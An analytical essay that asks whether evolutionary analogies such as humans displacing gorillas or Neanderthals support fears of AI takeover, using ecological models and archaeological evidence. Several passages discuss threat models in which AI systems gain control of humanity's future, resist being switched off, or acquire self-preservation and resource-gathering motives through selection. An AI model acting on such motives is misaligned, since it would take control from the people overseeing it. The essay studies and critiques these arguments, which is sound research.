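# Can a newcomer displace a dominant species? Evolutionary analogies for AI takeoff and their limits

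## The argument from displaced species to AI

Evolutionary analogies for artificial intelligence (AI) compare the arrival of machines more capable than people to the arrival of humans among other animals. Humans began as one of many primate species, few in number and living in part of one continent. Human decisions now determine whether gorillas keep their forests. Many writers on AI risk infer that AI systems could gain similar power over humans. Some add that the change could be sudden, because humans rose quickly by evolutionary standards.

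The worry goes back at least to 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) treats Turing's remark as a natural response to the puzzle of how humans can keep power forever over systems more powerful than themselves. The puzzle arises because intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, and humans will build systems more intelligent than they are.

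### The second species argument

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set this reasoning out in premises in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024). AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI may develop, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or loses its long-term prospects for good. Lightly reworded, the premises are:

1. Humans dominate other animals, to the point of driving some extinct, primarily because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
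2. So if another "species" comes along with better cognitive abilities than humans have, control over the future will pass out of human hands, and most of the value that the future could have held will be lost.
3. AI will be such a "species", and will take first place in cognitive ability from humans.

The first premise combines an observation, that humans usually get a piece of land when other animals also want it, with an explanation, that they get it because they are more cognitively capable. The objections that AI Impacts lists challenge the explanation, which one can doubt while accepting the observation. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, yet it is hard to name a sense in which elephants dominate moths. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly notes that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but never had the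 fate of the mice in their hands. So greater intelligence does not always bring greater dominance. A defender of the premise has to hold that something changes near the human level, or that only certain abilities bring dominance.

It is unclear which abilities those would be. Skill at arithmetic is not enough, since pocket calculators are better at it than people but do not dominate them. Russell points out that a search engine has a very good memory but cannot plan, and that the reverse is true of a chess program. He therefore expects no single moment at which AI overtakes human intelligence. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by AI Impacts, attributes human dominance to "cognitive and coordination abilities". This is a little more specific, though some critics would credit culture rather than individual intelligence.

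The second premise combines the claim that humans would lose control with the claim that the future would lose most of its value. Losing control does not by itself make the future bad, because the future might still be good if the new "species" wanted roughly what people want. The argument therefore needs a claim about what AI systems would aim at, and the shorter versions differ mainly in whether they include one.

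Russell calls his version "the gorilla problem". In *Human Compatible* (2019) he recalls that about ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and he asks how gorillas feel about it. The problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Russell does make a claim about the machines' aims. Developers build a machine to pursue a fixed objective, but they cannot specify human preferences completely, so a highly competent machine pursues the objective they wrote down rather than the one they meant.

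The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the comparison earlier. In *Superintelligence*, a short reply to the website Edge's annual question, Bostrom (2009) argued that humans are dominant because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth, and that brains also gave rise to complex societies and accumulated technology. In a book with the same title, Bostrom (2014) argued that just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, the fate of humans would come to depend on a superintelligence, a machine that surpasses human brains in general intelligence. He granted that humans have one advantage, which is that they make the first move. But when he later responded to the suggestion of an off switch, he asked why chimpanzees had never switched off humanity.

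The name "second species argument" comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In *AGI safety from first principles* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do well across a wide range of tasks), Ngo (2020) warns that humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He thought this short form was too vague and expanded it into four claims: (1) people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; (2) those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals; (3) those goals will conflict with human ones; and (4) the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. Ngo sees "a significant chance" of all this happening if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it. The third claim fills the gap in the AI Impacts version, and a reader who rejects it can accept the claims about gorillas and still reject the conclusion.

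Carlsmith, by contrast, reduced the argument to one premise. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), the premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith says the logic is very far from airtight. In a note, he gives a further claim that he may add if there is time: if superintelligent AIs end up with goals that conflict with human interests, people will not be able to stop them. This addition reintroduces the claim about AIs' aims as a condition.

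One can also argue for AI risk without mentioning animals. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, analyses a version with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Someone defending a premise like the second can cite the actual case of gorillas and chimpanzees, which lost control over their future when humans became far more powerful than them.

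### Dominance

Here, dominance means the power of one species or group to decide how to use land and resources and whether others survive. A species can be numerous or have a large biomass (total living weight) without being dominant. On a dairy farm, the mice may be the most numerous mammals and the cows have most of the biomass, but the farm family is dominant because it decides which field becomes pasture and which cow goes to slaughter.

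Dominance also comes in degrees, since the family wants to get rid of the mice but cannot. Carlsmith grants that human control over the fate of other species still has limits. Groups, as well as individuals, can be dominant. He notes that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology, such as countries and companies, and that AI systems could form groups too.

Russell's definition of power fits this usage. He says an agent has power if it can achieve its objectives whatever others want or do. On either definition, counting AI systems or the computers that run them is not enough to determine who is in control.

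### Selection, training and culture

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring inherit some of the variation, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Over many generations, the variants that leave more offspring become common. Nobody plans the result. A trait spreads because it helps in the present environment, not because it will be useful later.

AI developers produce abilities by another route. A modern AI system is usually a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, or weights, that together turn an input (a stretch of text, say) into an output (a guess at the next word). During training a program compares the guess with the right answer and computes an error. It then works out, for every weight, whether raising or lowering that weight would shrink the error, and moves each one a small step in the better direction:

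new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

The program repeats this an enormous number of times, in a procedure called gradient descent. People choose the data, the measure of error and the layout of the network, but they do not write its abilities by hand. People compare training with evolution because in both, many small changes produce a capable learner whose inner workings nobody designed. But gradient descent calculates which way to change the network, while selection works only through which individuals happen to reproduce.

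Humans also get abilities from cumulative culture. Each generation learns knowledge and techniques from the last and adds to them, eventually accumulating more than one person could invent. Without this culture, people are not especially impressive animals. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that in many places a person without education or help would fare worse than a chimpanzee.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or begins to transform the world. These two changes could happen in different years, so writers who disagree about takeoff are sometimes measuring different things. Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

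The AI researcher Paul Christiano preferred to measure takeoff by economic growth. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one. At growth of 3 per cent a year, output takes about 23 years to double. A four-year doubling needs about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100 per cent. A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore still be an upheaval, and might well count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. It counts as slow because people would have several years of extraordinary growth as warning before growth became faster still.

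Daniel Kokotajlo, in an analysis for AI Impacts, searched history for growth faster than "slow" by this standard. He found two cases in which world output doubled over some period without ever having doubled before within a period four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within four thousand years. It also seems to have doubled in the six thousand years before that, around the beginnings of farming, with no sign of an earlier doubling within twenty-four thousand years, although records from that time are sparse. Applied to periods of any length, Christiano's test measures how abruptly growth speeds up, so a change that takes a thousand years can still count as abrupt.

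Progress is continuous if it follows the earlier trend, and discontinuous if it jumps many years ahead of that trend at once. If some measure of AI ability has doubled every year for a decade, another ten years of doubling would multiply it about a thousandfold, and that would still be continuous progress. The same gain in a single month would be a discontinuity of about ten years.

### Three uses of evolution

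Writers appeal to evolution for three different purposes, and often within the same few paragraphs.

In one argument, AI is a rival species that could displace humans and take control. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, describes the simplest form of his fears as "evolutionary": a smarter competitor might unexpectedly outmatch humanity, as humans outmatched gorillas.

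The human rise is also used to forecast how fast AI ability will grow, with no rivalry involved. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* discusses the argument that human progress was very rapid compared with what came before, which supports the idea that AIs will also start to improve very rapidly at some point. Christiano's reply to this argument has been influential.

The last part of the argument concerns motives, and it treats AI systems as a population under selection. Companies and users copy some systems widely and abandon others. If the systems that spread are the ones that are good at getting copied, AI systems might come to protect their own survival or gather resources for the same reason animals do, whatever their designers intended.

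These claims are independent. AI systems could displace humans gradually, over a century of steady progress, or they could improve suddenly and still follow instructions. The displacement argument needs some account of what AI systems would aim at. Selection is one candidate, and another is Russell's badly specified objective, which involves no competition among AI systems. Evidence that humans rose suddenly therefore bears on speed, but leaves open whether AI systems would have goals that people would object to.

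### When an analogy is evidence

All three are arguments from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: one thing resembles another in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the other has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the form alone does not separate good arguments from bad. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that they turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too had inhabitants. The resemblances were real, but Reid had not shown that any of them was the reason the Earth has life.

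In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds for their effect on spasms. One of them, meperidine, had a chemical structure like morphine's and made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it would share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it was an effective painkiller. Schaumann relied on fewer similarities than Reid did, but they supported his conclusion much more strongly because a drug's structure has much to do with how it acts on the body.

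In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relations in an analogy. Horizontal relations are the similarities between the two cases, and vertical relations hold within each case, such as the causal link between a drug's structure and its effects. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) summarises Hesse as holding that causal relations are part of what makes a scientific analogy fruitful. A comparison with evolution is therefore evidence about AI to the extent that the cause of the evolutionary outcome is also present in the case of AI. Differences between the cases likewise matter to the extent that they affect that cause. The difference between wet brains and dry computers matters little unless it does so, but it may matter a lot that people can steer much of AI development, while chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

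| Use of evolution | Outcome in the first case | What has to be present with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Humans gained control over the fate of other species | Whatever gave humans that control |
| Speed | Human abilities appear to have grown very quickly after a long slow period | Whatever made the growth quick |
| Motives | Animals behave in ways that favour their own survival and reproduction | Variation and inheritance, with success at spreading deciding which variants become common |

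Sound analogies range from those that support a firm prediction to those that only give a reason to look further. In 1860 Darwin wrote that his comparison between the breeding of domestic animals and selection in nature made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree". Carlsmith also places the chimpanzee argument near the weaker end, calling it "suggestive, but far from airtight". He bases his estimate of the risk on a separate argument with six premises, none of which involves another species. They concern incentives, the difficulty of controlling AI systems and how people would deploy them. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

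## When a small population can displace a larger one

Humans were once few, so the displacement argument needs a group that starts small to be able to overtake one that starts large. A slight but lasting advantage in growth is enough. Suppose that newcomers and incumbents each grow at a steady rate, and let s be the newcomers' rate minus the incumbents'. The ratio of newcomers to incumbents at time t is then

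R(t) = R(0) · e^(st)

where R(0) is the ratio at the start and e is a constant, about 2.718. Going from 1 newcomer per 100 incumbents to 100 newcomers per incumbent multiplies the ratio by 10,000. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so the change is complete when s times t reaches 9.2. That takes about 920 years at an advantage of 1 per cent a year, and about 9,200 years at 0.1 per cent.

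Because of the logarithm, starting numbers matter less than one might expect. Newcomers who began at 1 to 10,000 would need only another 460 years at the 1 per cent advantage. The early stage is also easy to overlook, because newcomers who began at 1 to 100 are still outnumbered ten to one after 230 years, a quarter of the way through. The two groups draw level at 460 years, and 230 years later the newcomers lead by ten to one.

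Neanderthals had disappeared within about 5,000 years of modern humans' arrival in Europe, according to Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016). To go from one modern human per 100 Neanderthals to 100 per Neanderthal in that time, the modern human population would have needed to grow 0.18 per cent a year faster, or less than 5 per cent per generation, a difference nobody alive at the time would have noticed. A population that doubled every year relative to its rival, as copied software might, would make the same shift in a little over 13 years.

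The formula assumes that the advantage lasts, and it covers only the ratio between the two groups. Incumbents can fall to a tiny share of the total while their own numbers keep rising, in which case they have not been displaced. Their numbers will decline only if the two groups interfere with each other.

A small population may not need an advantage to displace a larger one. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) modelled Neanderthals and modern humans as equally fit, with their shares of the population changing only through chance and migration. Repeated migration of modern humans from Africa was enough to replace the Neanderthals. They propose the model as a null hypothesis, to be ruled out before crediting modern humans with any superiority, and they could not rule it out for a wide range of assumptions.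 However, the newcomers were few only where they arrived, because more kept coming from Africa.

### Competition for the same resources

Ecologists use the Lotka–Volterra competition equations for two populations that limit each other's growth. In the form that *Coexistence and duality in competing species models* (2018) uses, with the newcomer as species 1 and the incumbent as species 2, they are:

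dN1/dt = r1·N1·(1 − (N1 + α12·N2)/K1)

dN2/dt = r2·N2·(1 − (N2 + α21·N1)/K2)

N1 and N2 are the numbers of newcomers and incumbents, and dN1/dt and dN2/dt are the rates at which those numbers change. Each species has an intrinsic growth rate, r, which is its growth rate per head when nothing limits it, and a carrying capacity, K, which is the number the environment can support when the other species is absent. The competition coefficient α12 measures how much one incumbent slows the newcomers' growth relative to one extra newcomer. If α12 is 0.5, two incumbents slow it as much as one extra newcomer does. Likewise, α21 measures the newcomers' effect on the incumbents.

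Suppose a handful of newcomers arrive where the incumbents have filled the environment. N1 is then close to zero and N2 equals K2, so the newcomers' growth rate per head is r1·(1 − α12·K2/K1). This is positive if

K1 > α12·K2

and the newcomers then increase however few they are. To find out whether they go on to exclude the incumbents, imagine the reverse situation, with the newcomers at their full number K1 and only a few incumbents left. The incumbents recover if K2 > α21·K1 and die out if K2 < α21·K1. Putting the two tests together gives four outcomes.

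| Can newcomers grow when rare? | Can incumbents recover when rare? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes: K1 > α12·K2 | No: K2 < α21·K1 | Newcomers exclude the incumbents |
| Yes: K1 > α12·K2 | Yes: K2 > α21·K1 | Both survive |
| No: K1 < α12·K2 | Yes: K2 > α21·K1 | Incumbents keep the newcomers out |
| No: K1 < α12·K2 | No: K2 < α21·K1 | Starting numbers decide |

Neither test includes the intrinsic growth rates. Faster breeding brings the outcome sooner, but it does not let a species exclude a rival that uses the land better.

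If two species live on exactly the same things, both coefficients are 1. In one such case, the land can support 1,000 incumbents or 1,100 newcomers, because the newcomers get slightly more out of it. Ten newcomers arrive. They can multiply because the land can support more of them than the 1,000 incumbents already there. Once the incumbents are rare, they cannot recover because the newcomers keep the total population above 1,000. The newcomers therefore replace the incumbents completely. If both species have an intrinsic growth rate of 2 per cent a year, the newcomers' actual growth rate is higher than the incumbents' by a little under 0.2 percentage points a year, and the ratio of newcomers to incumbents takes about 4,800 years to go from 1:100 to 100:1.

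If the newcomers' carrying capacity is 990, slightly below the incumbents', they die out. At 1,010 they displace the incumbents completely. There is therefore a capability threshold, which the newcomers cross by using the land about 2 per cent better. But at 1,010 their advantage is only about 0.02 per cent a year, and the same swing takes about 46,000 years. In this model displacement is slowest just beyond the threshold, so a sharp threshold is not evidence of a sudden takeover.

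Incumbents are harder to exclude when the overlap is only partial. If both coefficients are 0.5 and the newcomers' capacity is again 1,100, the populations settle at 800 newcomers and 600 incumbents. To exclude the incumbents, the newcomers would need a capacity above 2,000, twice that of the incumbents. The overlap between Neanderthals and modern humans seems to have been large. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) concluded that the two used similar niches. How much AI systems would overlap with people is less obvious. They do not need food, but they need electricity, and data centres and power plants need land.

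### When starting numbers decide

Both coefficients can also be so high that neither species can grow when rare. Each species then harms the other more than it harms itself. Using up food rarely has this effect on its own, but direct interference can. *Nucleation beyond Equilibrium* (2026) gives toxin release as an example, and *Majority consensus thresholds in competitive Lotka--Volterra populations* (2024) notes that biologists can engineer such interference into microbes with standard genetic parts. When both coefficients are this high, the system has two stable states, each with only one species, and the starting sizes of the two populations determine which state it reaches.

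Suppose both competition coefficients are 1.5, both carrying capacities are 1,000, and the growth rates are equal. A few newcomers among 1,000 incumbents shrink at half their intrinsic growth rate, even though the two species have the same parameters. If 400 newcomers face 600 incumbents, crowding makes both populations shrink, but the newcomers shrink faster and eventually vanish. If 600 newcomers face 400 incumbents, the incumbents vanish instead.

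Better use of the land lowers the number of newcomers needed. With the incumbents' capacity fixed at 1,000, the boundary works out as follows.

| Newcomers' carrying capacity | Newcomers needed per 100 incumbents |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | more than 100 |
| 1,100 | more than 62 |
| 1,200 | more than 38 |
| 1,300 | more than 21 |
| 1,400 | more than 9 |
| above 1,500 | any number |

A group of 20 facing 100 incumbents dies out if its capacity is 1,300 but takes over if its capacity is 1,310, an improvement of less than 1 per cent. A group of 5 with a capacity of 1,310 would still lose, so the threshold depends on both ability and numbers. To succeed from almost nothing, a newcomer must be more than 50 per cent better than the incumbent, whereas an advantage of 1 per cent was enough when the two species merely shared resources.

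These boundaries are exact only because the equations leave out chance and changes in ability, and assume that all members of a species are alike and that every individual mixes with every other. *Nucleation beyond Equilibrium* uses the equations as a minimal model to isolate the effect of local antagonism, and does not claim that they describe real communities in general.

### Culture and population size

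Humans can learn to get more out of the same land, so a fixed carrying capacity is a poor assumption for them. In *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) added a culture level to the Lotka–Volterra equations. One can think of this level as the number or quality of a population's tools and techniques. Larger populations are more likely to produce innovations that raise it, and a higher level raises the carrying capacity, which lets the population grow further.

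With this feedback, an isolated population can be stable either at a large size with a high culture level or at a small size with a low one. A later version of the model, in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018), counts skilled individuals instead of measuring a culture level. In one example, a region supports 20 people if fewer than 11 are skilled, and 50 if 11 or more are. People learn the skill and lose it at rates that leave half of any population skilled in the long run. A population of 20 therefore has 10 skilled members, one too few for the higher capacity, and stays at 20. A population of 50 has 25 and stays at 50. If the smaller population reached 22 with half its members skilled, it would grow to 50 without any change in its members' innate ability.

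Suppose newcomers in the high state meet incumbents in the low state, with both competition coefficients at 0.5. The newcomers can grow because 50 is more than half of 20, but the incumbents cannot recover because 20 is less than half of 50. The newcomers win because of their history, even if the two species are identical at birth.

A small group has trouble keeping this advantage because it takes many people to sustain a high level of culture. In a population of 20, for example, 15 people might be skilled, five more than usual. The land will support 50 people for now, but the extra skill is fading. To keep its advantage, the population has to pass 22 before the number of skilled people drops below 11. This is more likely if population grows faster than culture changes. Gilpin and colleagues found that the same condition makes an initially smaller population more likely to exclude a larger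 one. According to Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction*, the minimum number of newcomers needed to displace a larger population also fell as their cultural lead grew. It fell further when the lead also made them stronger competitors, which in turn widened the lead.

Gilpin and colleagues describe the incumbent populations in these contests as comparatively but "not absolutely" large. The qualification matters because a very large incumbent population could presumably sustain a high level of culture itself.

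Wakano and colleagues then spread the two species over space, with modern humans in the high state on one side and Neanderthals in the low state on the other. With coefficients of 0.5, the newcomers advance in two waves. After the first, the two species coexist at about 13 each. The second raises the newcomers to 50 and eliminates the incumbents. With coefficients of 0.1, the second wave leaves about 15 incumbents alongside 48 newcomers. If the skill is hard enough to sustain, the second wave retreats, the newcomers' dense population collapses, and both species coexist at low numbers. So a long period of coexistence at equal numbers, with no visible superiority among the newcomers, doesn't show whether they will replace the incumbents.

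Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, object that models which assume modern humans were superior competitors have, "not surprisingly", confirmed that Neanderthals would probably have gone extinct. Wakano and colleagues concede that it may be special pleading to assume that luck put every modern population in the high state and every Neanderthal one in the low state, but they answer that replacement still follows when only the modern populations nearest the frontier start in the high state. Among recent hunter-gatherers, the number of tool types does not rise with population size, which fits poorly with the proposed link between numbers and culture. Wakano and colleagues reply that the groups in the sample may all be near the same stable state, which is possible but makes the link harder to test.

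A more serious limitation is that the incumbents in the 2018 model cannot learn from the newcomers, because skills pass only within a species. If incumbents could copy the better tools, they might reach the high state themselves, and the newcomers' lead would last only as long as the copying took.

### Fighting

Numbers matter far more when the two sides fight directly. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed equations in which casualties depend on each force's size and fighting value, as *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation* explains. The implications of these equations depend on how the fighters meet. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* distinguishes battles in which members of the larger group gang up on isolated opponents from battles made up of duels, in which the larger group's spare members wait their turn.

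Suppose everyone can attack at once. If n newcomers each disable a incumbents per minute, and m incumbents each disable b newcomers per minute, then

dn/dt = −b·m and dm/dt = −a·n

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that a·n² − b·m² stays constant, so the newcomers win if a·n² is greater than b·m². Under this rule, called Lanchester's square law, a side outnumbered ten to one needs 100 times the effectiveness per fighter. In a series of duels, the two sides' losses stay in the fixed ratio b to a, so a·n − b·m is constant instead. Under this linear law, the smaller side needs only 10 times the effectiveness.

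If 1,000 fighters face 100 of equal skill, the larger side loses about 5 people under the square law and 100 under the linear law. At 100 to 1, each fighter on the smaller side would need to be 10,000 times as effective for the sides to be evenly matched under the square law, and 100 times as effective under the linear law. The newcomers who replaced a population 100 times their number by competing for resources needed an advantage of only 1 per cent, but also a long time.

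A small force can reduce the advantage that the square law gives a larger enemy by dividing that enemy. If the 1,000 come in ten separate groups of 100, the smaller side of 100 has to overcome 100² ten times in succession rather than 1,000² at once. Its members then need to be only a little over 10 times as effective as their opponents. So how well incumbents are protected by their numbers depends on whether they can fight together.

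Plowes and Adams (2005), in *An empirical test of Lanchester's square law*, set groups of fire ants against each other in different numerical ratios and recorded the deaths. A group's fighting ability rose roughly in proportion to its size, as Lanchester's linear law predicts, and not with the square of its size. Large groups therefore did not have the extra advantage they would have gained if several ants had been able to concentrate their attacks on one opponent.

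Terrain also affects how well strong fighters do against large numbers of weaker ones. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, pitted a fixed number of Australian meat ants, which are strong fighters, against increasing numbers of the weaker Argentine ants. Fewer meat ants died in complex arenas than in simple open ones, which is consistent with the idea that obstacles break a battle into smaller fights, where individual strength counts for more. Both experiments involve animals that fight at close quarters, so they are weak evidence about weapons that work at a distance, where many attackers can easily concentrate on one target.

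### Groups too small to survive

Very small groups often struggle to grow because their members have trouble finding mates and have too few companions to hunt with, to guard a kill or to help with children. Ecologists call this fall in growth at low numbers an Allee effect. The Lotka–Volterra test for a rare newcomer leaves it out, because the test assumes that a species does best when it is rare and its members compete least with each other for food.

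Vaesen and colleagues modelled one part of it, the share of females who breed each year:

E = E0 · N/(N + A)

E0 is the share of females that would breed if small numbers were no obstacle, N is the population and A is the strength of the Allee effect. When N equals A, half as many females breed as would otherwise. The baseline was one birth per woman every three years, as among recent hunter-gatherers, and without any Allee effect the simulated population grew by only about 0.8 per cent a year. For a population of 1,000, an effect strong enough to lengthen the gap between births from three years to four led to extinction in all ten runs, each of which covered up to 10,000 years. At a gap of 3.6 years, only some runs ended in extinction. Both gaps fall within the range of 2.3 to 5.4 years that anthropologists have observed among living hunter-gatherers.

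The same formula gives a rough minimum number of founders. If the annual birth rate would be 4 per cent without the Allee effect and the death rate is 3.2 per cent, births exceed deaths only when N is more than four times A. With A at 10, a group of 30 shrinks and a group of 50 grows, even on land with no incumbents. The simulations set A at 200 for the 3.6-year gap and 301 for the four-year gap, which would put the minimum at 800 and about 1,200. A population of 1,000 lies between the two, which fits the results.

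A small founding group can die out by chance even without an Allee effect. If each individual leaves 1.01 surviving offspring on average, with the usual random variation, one founder's line has only about a 2 per cent chance of lasting. The chance that at least one line lasts is about 18 per cent with ten founders and about 87 per cent with a hundred. Many newcomers with a real advantage would therefore have vanished without trace, so the successful ones that people now study are a biased sample.

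Allee effects can also work against incumbents. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans may have contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction simply by settling between their groups, without outcompeting them. If the groups in a population of 5,000 can no longer meet and intermarry, they may in effect be a hundred separate bands of 50, each with its own risk of dying out.

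## Neanderthals and modern humans

The Neanderthals are the closest biological parallel to what worries writers on AI, because one kind of human replaced another that had lived on the same land for hundreds of thousands of years. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) dates Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. After that, modern humans, who had spread there from Africa, were the only humans in the region. Both populations made stone tools and hunted large animals. If greater ability determines which population ends up with the land, even a modest difference in ability should have mattered here.

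### The dates

Modern humans were in northwestern Europe from about 47,000 years ago, according to Bossoms Mesa and colleagues. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* says the Neanderthals probably disappeared 41,000 to 39,000 years ago. On those figures, the two populations shared the continent for 6,000 to 8,000 years, although radiocarbon dates for bone tools from Belgium suggest that they never overlapped there.

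Some estimates have Neanderthals surviving longer. Sánchez Goñi (2020), in *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution*, puts their replacement at about 36,000 years ago, and Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* describes small groups in southern Spain about 37,000 years ago. Late dates need checking because contamination can make a bone look younger than it is. Radiocarbon dating measures how much of a bone's radioactive carbon remains, and after 43,000 years only about 0.5 per cent does. If modern carbon from glue or varnish makes up 0.5 per cent of the sample, a 43,000-year-old bone looks about 38,000 years old.

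*Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Neanderthal specimen from Goyet cave in Belgium whose date is probably too young because of varnish. The specimen was dated to 37,000 to 36,000 years ago. But its mitochondrial DNA, a small part of the genome that children inherit only from their mothers, is identical to that of another specimen from the cave dated to 43,000 to 42,000 years ago.

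### Modern humans who did not stay

Modern humans reached the Neanderthals more than once before replacing them. *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* (Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2026) describes several dispersals out of Africa, of which only the most recent, beginning around 60,000 years ago, led to a permanent population in Europe. According to UNIAN's *Neanderthals Did Not Go Extinct Because of the Climate*, Joshua Akey's team at Princeton found traces of interbreeding from three periods: 200,000 to 250,000, 100,000 to 120,000, and 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. In the Mandrin cave in the Rhône valley, archaeologists found the milk tooth of a modern human child who lived about 54,000 years ago. Modern human layers there alternate with Neanderthal ones, so Neanderthals returned after the newcomers had gone.

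This history counts against the simplest capability explanation, that modern humans displaced Neanderthals wherever they arrived, but doesn't refute it. Small founding groups often die out by chance even when they have an advantage, and the last arrivals may have brought better techniques than their predecessors. But if better techniques explain their success, their advantage came from what they had learned rather than from innate ability.

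### How many there were

Most figures for the Neanderthal population are genetic estimates of its effective size, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety by chance at the same rate as the real one. Vaesen and colleagues cite estimates of 3,000 to 3,900, and Akey's team has lowered its figure from 3,400 to about 2,400. The real population can be many times larger, and estimates of the number of Neanderthals alive at one time run from 5,000 to 70,000.

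Nobody has a comparable headcount for the modern humans who arrived. They were very probably a minority in Europe as a whole at first, because they were entering a continent that Neanderthals already occupied from Iberia to the Caucasus. This is inferred from their direction of travel, not measured, and it may not hold for any particular valley. Trejo, Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues (2026), in *Linking prey biomass and Neanderthal population*, estimate that the upper valley of the Lozoya River in central Spain could have supported between 14 and 33 Neanderthals. A band of 30 modern humans could have outnumbered the residents of such a valley on arrival.

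The newcomers were a small offshoot of what was probably the larger species. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues note that Neanderthals had a much lower effective population size than modern humans. The newcomers may not have stayed in the minority for long. Banks and colleagues used 9 Neanderthal sites and 17 modern human sites for the period from 40,200 to 38,600 years ago, and 5 and 24 for the next two thousand years. Site counts are a poor measure of population, and these include only sites with dates that the team trusted, but they suggest that the newcomers had become the majority by the end.

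### Competition for the same prey

To separate the effects of competition from those of climate, Banks and colleagues used a computer program to identify the temperatures, rainfall and terrain associated with each population's sites, then mapped where in Europe those conditions occurred during three successive climate phases. In the last phase, which was milder and began 38,600 years ago, Neanderthals kept to Mediterranean regions. The conditions they had lived in during the preceding cold phase now covered a larger area than the one they used. Because modern humans were spreading at the same time, the team concluded that modern humans had pushed the Neanderthals out.

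The argument depends on five Neanderthal sites. The projected map covered three or four of them, depending on how strictly one reads it, and the team calculated that chance alone would produce a match this good 6 to 14 per cent of the time. A worse problem has since emerged, which is that on current dates Neanderthals had probably disappeared before the phase in question began. If contamination has made the five sites look younger than they are, the retreat to the Mediterranean may be partly a dating error.

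*Neanderthals versus Modern Humans* (Fabre, Condemi and colleagues, 2011) compared the two groups' diets. Nitrogen-15, the heavier form of nitrogen, becomes more concentrated at each step from plant to grazer to hunter. Together with the forms of carbon in bone, it gives a rough record of the protein a person ate over about ten years. The team assembled measurements from 599 human and animal specimens and calculated which mixtures of three food sources could have produced the nitrogen and carbon values in the human specimens. The source richest in nitrogen-15 made up 48 to 67 per cent of the mixture for Neanderthals, 58 to 72 per cent for modern humans of the same period, and 30 to 51 per cent for later modern humans.

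These percentages are useful only for comparing the groups, and the team assumed that everyone ate the same three kinds of food. In southwestern Europe, one individual represented the whole modern human population. Still, the diets look similar enough for the two populations to have competed when prey ran short. Both studies concern the part of the competition equations that describes how much the two populations' needs overlapped. Neither study measures which population could feed more people from the same land, which is the difference a capability gap would have to produce.

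### Small numbers alone

Vaesen and colleagues gave their simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, so that no assumed inferiority could affect the result. They tested inbreeding separately from the other risks small populations face. Everyone carries some gene variants that harm a child only when inherited from both parents, which is more likely when the parents are related. With as many lethal variants as researchers have estimated for modern humans, only populations of 50 were at risk of dying out, and they did so in about one simulation in ten. Even if the Neanderthals had lived in a hundred separate populations of that size, all of them would have had to die out for inbreeding alone to explain the extinction.

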